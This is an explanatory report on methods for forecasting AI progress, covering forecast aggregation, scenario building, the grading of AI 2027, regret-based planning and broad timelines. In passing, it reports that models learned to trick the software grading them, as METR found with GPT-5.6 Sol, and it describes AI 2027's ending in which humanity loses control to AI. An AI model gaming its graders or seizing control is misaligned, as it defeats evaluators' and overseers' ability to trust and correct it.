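Intermediate indicators give forecasters feedback sooner. A researcher can ask about time horizons next year and research automation the year after, as well as about AGI in 2040. Sempere recommends an approach from CSET, an American technology-policy centre, which combines several overlapping questions into an index of a vague concept. An indicator helps only if it is connected to the final outcome, and that connection also needs evidence. FRI's next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when FRI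 will be able to compare accuracy at one to three years with accuracy at five to eight.

Conditional questions separate a forecast from the assumptions behind it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated risks under specified scenarios of AI progress so that the institute could partly isolate the extra risk from rapid progress. But a conditional forecast doesn't necessarily measure cause and effect. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that a pause halves the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in either case. If a pause is more likely when progress is fast, comparing forecasts with and without a pause will understate its effect.

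| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose a pause | 60% | 10% |
| Superhuman AI researcher without a pause | 90% | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher with a pause | 45% | 10% |

If a pause happens, progress was probably fast, so the conditional forecast is 40%. If none happens, progress was probably slow, and the forecast is 42%. A government comparing these figures would conclude that a pause does almost nothing, although imposing one regardless of the pace of progress lowers the chance from 55% to 28%. The question therefore has to specify what would stay the same with and without the policy. Forecasts about conditions that never occur can't be scored.

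Frequent revisions let forecasters use new evidence, and AI Futures Project intends to revise its dates regularly. Revisions can also show whether forecasters respond too slowly to evidence. Forecasters who expect to raise their estimate next year should raise it now, so their changes should have no predictable direction. FRI asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to predict the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One rise could reflect surprising news, but a long series of rises would suggest that forecasters respond too slowly.

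Written reasons make errors in forecasts easier to find. If two people both give 30%, one because of chip shortages and the other because of expected regulation, news about chips should change only the first person's forecast. LEAP's panelists wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in their first three surveys.

AI systems can now produce forecasts and reasons cheaply enough to update them every day. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those were ordinary short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

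### Averages and weights

Combining forecasts usually helps because individual errors partly cancel. In FRI's tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it did not beat a simple extension of the trend.

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities. Another is to average their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 25.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 9%. The second method gives more weight to confident forecasts near 0% or 100%, which makes the combined forecast better if the confidence reflects knowledge but worse if it comes from a mistaken model.

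Both averages can be too moderate when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees independent evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence should reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but either average stays at 80%. If both people saw the same evidence, 80% is right.

A forecaster can also weight models by their past errors. For two unbiased models with typical errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the best weight on the first model is

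w₁ = (s₂² − ρs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)

If two models have typical errors of one and two doublings, and those errors are independent, the better model gets 80% of the weight and the combined error is 0.89 doublings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the better model gets all the weight. AI models have so few resolved forecasts that these errors and correlations are themselves uncertain, so equal weights are often safer among models of similar quality. Adding much weaker models can make the combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored 0.26 below.

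### Two models that disagree about feedback

Suppose two models start with a time horizon that currently doubles every four months. One has no feedback and keeps the doubling time constant. The other includes feedback from AI research, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both are used to estimate the probability that the horizon will grow at least 256-fold, or eight doublings, within two years. The model without feedback predicts 6 doublings and the model with feedback predicts 8.7. If their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, the probabilities are 2% and 76%.

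| Way of combining the models | Probability |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 39% |
| Average the predicted doublings, keeping the same error | 26% |
| Average the log odds | 21% |

If one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be, 39% is the correct answer. Averaging the predicted doublings gives 7.3, which is not the most likely outcome under either model, and hides the disagreement about feedback.

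New data can change the weights, though one year of data barely separates the models. After one year, the model without feedback predicts 3 doublings and the model with feedback predicts 3.4. If METR measures 3.5, with a typical error of half a doubling, that result is 1.6 times as likely under the model with feedback. That model's weight then rises from 50% to 62%, which alone moves the combined forecast from 39% to 48%.

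Averaging can't correct an assumption that both models share. Suppose both assume that the supply of chips will keep growing, but there is a 20% chance that this growth stops. If it does, eight doublings have only a 1% chance. The original 39% should then be 31% (0.8 × 39% + 0.2 × 1%). Adding 20 more models with the same assumption would make the forecasts look more consistent but leave the error unchanged.

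## Scenarios and plans for several futures

An averaged forecast can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. When two models give very different forecasts, the average may match neither, and a government that prepares for it may be ready for neither outcome. Scenario writers describe each future separately, as a course of events, so that planners can ask how a policy would work in it.

### Ways to build a scenario

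Corporate planners made scenarios popular. Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell described futures in which producing countries sharply raised the price of oil, shortly before they did so in 1973. Consultants later turned the practice into a routine. A team lists the forces that could affect its organisation, picks two that are both important and very uncertain, and gives each two extreme values. The two forces form the axes of a grid with four futures, and the team writes a story for each.

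Four scenarios built from two axes are easy to remember, but every other variable has to follow from those axes. For example, if the axes are the pace of AI progress and the number of leading developers, a future shaped mainly by an international treaty does not get its own scenario.

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, handles more variables. The analyst lists the variables and the states each can take, writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. The table does this for three variables: the pace of AI progress, whether one developer is far ahead, and whether the major powers have agreed binding limits on AI development. The pace has three possible states and the other two variables have two each, which gives 12 combinations.

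| | One developer far ahead, no limits | One developer far ahead, binding limits | Close rivals, no limits | Close rivals, binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Drop: rivals catch up | Drop: little reason to agree | Keep | Drop: little reason to agree |
| Progress is steady | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Progress accelerates | Keep | Drop: limits would slow it | Keep | Drop: limits would slow it |

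Seven combinations remain. There is a strong case for dropping acceleration under binding limits, because limits that worked would prevent acceleration. The other removals are judgements that could be wrong. For instance, a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks might lead governments to agree on limits even after progress had stalled.

Twenty-five yes-or-no variables have about 34 million combinations, too many to check one by one. But many contradictions involve only two variables. The 25 variables form 300 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of states, so the analyst can start by checking whether each of these 1,200 combinations is possible.

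A third approach is to write one detailed narrative that starts from the present and describes, date by date, what would happen next. Unlike filling in a table, writing a narrative forces the writer to explain how each step leads to the next, but it covers only one path.

### Ten endings from nine variables

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) presents its five AI scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and how far a single actor dominates development. To build them, CFG's staff started with 25 variables that could change major policy or investment decisions, then cut these to nine by setting aside those that were mainly causes or results of the others. Job losses, for example, depend largely on how well AI works without people.

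CFG turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no statement with a definition. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. "Narrow US lead" means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The nine statements give 512 possible combinations.

Some of the combinations CFG removed are close to contradictions. If an American company is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the American lead over China can't be under a year. CFG also removed futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without automated research, because it doubted that governments would then treat AI as urgent enough to race. It considered powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse plausible, but left them out because it thought cases of misuse would be more useful to policymakers.

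CFG describes four such rules, which together would still leave 210 combinations. Its staff grouped the remaining futures into about ten storylines, so most of the narrowing relied on their judgement. The procedure adds a public record of the variables and many of the choices, which other people can dispute.

Twenty outside experts, none with direct industry ties, then reviewed the drafts. Some feedback suggested that an arms race might settle into a long rivalry instead of leading to war, so CFG wrote an ending for each possibility. It also quantified the scenarios to make them easier to compare. The compute used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, the slowest scenario, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, the fastest. Growth slows over time in both.

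CFG chose not to assign likelihoods to its five scenarios. It selected them partly for their relevance to policy, so readers can't infer probabilities by counting them, for example by giving a plateau a 20% chance because one of the five scenarios describes one.

The Plateau scenario may be wrong about dates. In it, shortages of data and investment have slowed progress by late 2026, but METR estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before. Plateau correctly predicted that models would learn to trick the software that grades them, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress could also stall later, so the scenario is useful for testing plans.

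### A single story with dates

*AI 2027* follows one path in much more detail. Kokotajlo and Lifland published it with three co-authors in April 2025. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first and continued period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts, and published separate research on questions such as when AI would outperform the best programmers.

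The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of AI agents. Agent-1 helps with AI research in late 2025. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, arrives in September 2027 and runs as 300,000 copies. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and humanity loses control to AI. The "slowdown" ending, written afterward, shows a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

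Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, defends the scenario format by pointing to one that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The post suggests that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. This is some evidence that a skilled writer can foresee the general course of events. But the 2021 scenario became well known because its predictions held up well, and nobody has counted the similar scenarios that failed.

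The AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Research for the scenario led the group to simulate training runs explicitly in its forecasting model. This change also lets the group estimate how limits on compute would affect progress.

### How AI 2027 has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which the authors published in February 2026, compares the first part of the story with what happened. The table shows some of the results. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix faults in real software.

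| Measure | AI 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. The authors later estimated that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They applied that pace to the rest of the scenario, which lengthens the 21 months to 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

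The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the authors averaged across categories to keep compute from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a median of 84%, which would start the takeoff in about May 2027. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was 66% of the pace shown on the group's original graph, which contained an error, but 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from its model.

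The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own work and some of the predictions were easy. They acknowledge that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. One reader asked how they could grade the prediction about OpenBrain's lead without saying which real company was ahead.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. It called the story's mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority, more of a miss. The story's prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones was about right, as the measured gap was about seven months. The largest quantitative error was in predicting public attention. The survey the authors had chosen to measure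 how much people cared about AI showed no rise, although they believed that interest had grown.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They based this on METR's findings at Anthropic, which imply that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. That is an overall speed-up of about 1.5-fold if software accounts for a little over half of all progress, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest. At the low end of METR's range, the speed-up would be only about 1.2-fold, and reality would be behind the scenario.

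Time horizons suggest slower progress than the story predicted, though other measures can put progress ahead of it. The central trajectory that the authors used for grading reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Second-hand reports of METR's November results put recent models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI is 16 minutes, 1/450 of the predicted 120 hours, though benchmark tasks and researchers' assignments aren't directly comparable.

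### Detail, vividness and probability

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described experiments about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85% of participants in one version thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

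P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and they found it among professional forecasters too. In 1982, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations could have broken off for many other reasons.

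A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus argues that the story relies on vivid detail where it needs evidence. The agents become more capable, but the text barely explains how OpenBrain builds them, and at one important point it cuts to a briefing for the president instead. To show how unlikely the darker ending is, Marcus supposes that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, which gives a combined chance of 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion.

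That result depends heavily on Marcus's simplifying assumption that the developments are independent. They are not, because AI that automates research would make several of the later ones more likely. If the first development had a 5% chance, and each later one had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight would be about 1% (0.05 × 0.8⁷). Like any detailed account of the future, the exact story will almost certainly not happen. Policymakers need the probability of the broader kind of event, such as a loss of control over AI, which could happen in many ways.

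Marcus was right to doubt that AI agents would really advance AI research by the end of 2025. In their own grading, the authors found that agents helped with coding but much less with other research. Marcus also expected such agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years, but METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against that.

He also objects that the story gives no probabilities for alternatives. The authors did publish probabilities for superhuman coding in a separate appendix, where only one of three forecasts gave it an even chance by 2027. Outside the story, they also described it as one of many possible futures and planned prizes for the best alternatives.

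Some scenario writers avoid the problem by leaving out probabilities. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* warns that this avoids some errors of judgement but leaves planners open to many other biases. Leaving out probabilities also makes writers harder to hold to account. If CFG had given its Plateau scenario a 30% chance, people could eventually compare that figure with the outcome and with other forecasts, which they can't do when a scenario is described only as possible.

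### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Experiments suggest that scenarios can make judgement better or worse. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. They then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Philip Tetlock had experts consider detailed futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. Many experts then found so many of these futures plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

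Other results are more encouraging. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people who worked through several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps if their ranges were too narrow. In field experiments with transport experts, published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that using multiple scenarios led the experts to prefer more flexible investments, though it didn't reliably reduce their confidence.

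These studies measured people's judgements soon afterwards, so they can't show whether organisations that use scenarios make better decisions over the long run. They do support showing planners several scenarios instead of one, and checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100%.

### Testing a plan in many futures

Planners use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which experts can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out an approach now known as robust decision making. Analysts begin with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They build a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan to address those weaknesses and test it again.

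Lempert and others applied this to a water agency in Southern California. Its plan did poorly mainly when three things happened together: the climate became drier, less rain soaked into underground reserves, and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency could prepare for that combination and watch for signs of it without agreeing on how likely it was. Analysts choose the runs to cover a wide range of conditions, so the share of runs in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail.

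A planner can compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future. The table gives scores out of 100 for three hypothetical government plans, with regret in brackets. Progress is fast if AI transforms society within five years, medium if it takes five to 15 years, and slow if it takes longer. The staged plan builds expertise and testing capacity now and prepares emergency measures in case progress speeds up.

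| Plan | Fast | Medium | Slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures now | 70 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 (60) | 60 |
| Long-term programme | 10 (60) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 60 |
| Staged plan | 55 (15) | 70 (10) | 75 (15) | 15 |

The staged plan is nearly as good as the best plan in each of the three futures, though it is never the best itself. A planner who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose it without needing probabilities.

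But this rule is sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose someone adds a future in which emergency measures score 90, the staged plan scores 20 and the long-term programme scores 0. The staged plan's largest regret is now 70, so the rule selects emergency measures, even if the new future has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Planners therefore still have to judge which futures are likely enough to include.

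But a rough probability may be enough. If the medium and slow futures are equally likely, the staged plan has the best average score when the chance of fast progress is between about 22% and 68%. Below that range the long-term programme scores best, and above it emergency measures do. Two advisers who put the chance at 30% and 60% could therefore still recommend the same plan.

### Triggers and warning time

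Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat possible wars. These planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful on any timeline, including technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They distinguish these from policies that make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety rules if progress is fast, or waiting to see how jobs change if it is slower.

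One argument for planning around early dates is that preparing too late could be disastrous, while preparing too early mostly wastes money. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously but point out that acting early also has less visible drawbacks. For instance, heavy regulation can favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken far enough, the argument could also justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

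They recommend choosing observable triggers for reconsidering a plan. Two of their examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The right evidence depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when a dangerous capability first appears, which means testing models before release. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can begin once job losses occur, but governments need to set up the programmes years in advance.

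A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose a government wants emergency measures in place before AI's time horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours, and plans to start when it reaches two working weeks, or 80 hours. The warning time is

D × log₂(2,000/80) = 4.6 × D

where D is the doubling time. The table uses METR's three estimates of D from January 2026.

| Doubling time | Warning time |
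|---|---|
| 196 days | 30 months |
| 131 days | 20 months |
| 89 days | 14 months |

If the measures take 18 months to put in place, the plan fails at the fastest pace, because the government would need to start 6.2 doublings before the limit, at a horizon of about 28 hours. If reports of METR's November results are right, recent models had already passed that point. For much of 2026, METR had no task suite that could reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so officials could not have confirmed that AI had reached either trigger.

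Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them led to a dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute what the thresholds mean once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But a government that commits to nothing in advance can keep moving its threshold as AI approaches it. One compromise is a trigger that automatically starts a review and a few reversible steps, leaving larger measures to a later decision.

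### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for both early and late dates for transformative AI instead of choosing between them. He says informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them are very uncertain themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

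Ord warns against two bad responses to this uncertainty. An official might pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance of a volcanic eruption because experts also consider it credible that there won't be one. Another might wait for the uncertainty to clear, by which time it will probably be too late for most useful measures.

He recommends that governments hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But he thinks people already working on AI safety may neglect later dates. By 2035 there could be different leaders, companies and AI methods, so plans built around today's politics could be useless. A later arrival would also leave time for slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, which can grow in value for years.

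The November forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 make hedging against early arrival more urgent, but planning for later dates is still necessary. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi rejects any plan that assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, as well as any plan that assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback.

Ord needs a probability distribution over arrival dates for transformative AI to make choices, even if that distribution is wide. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has roughly a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first. If its arrival would make the book worthless, that risk lowers the book's expected value by only about 20%.

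More generally, suppose a slow project would be worth k times as much as the best quick alternative, but nothing if AI arrives first. It is the better choice if the chance of AI arriving first is below

1 − 1/k

For a slow project worth three times the alternative, the limit is 67%, so someone who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving first and someone who gives it 50% should both choose the slow project. If the slow project is worth only 1.5 times as much, the limit is 33%, and only the first person should choose it. Ord adds that early work on AI safety may be especially valuable because few people are doing it yet. That raises the value of the quick alternative and so lowers k.
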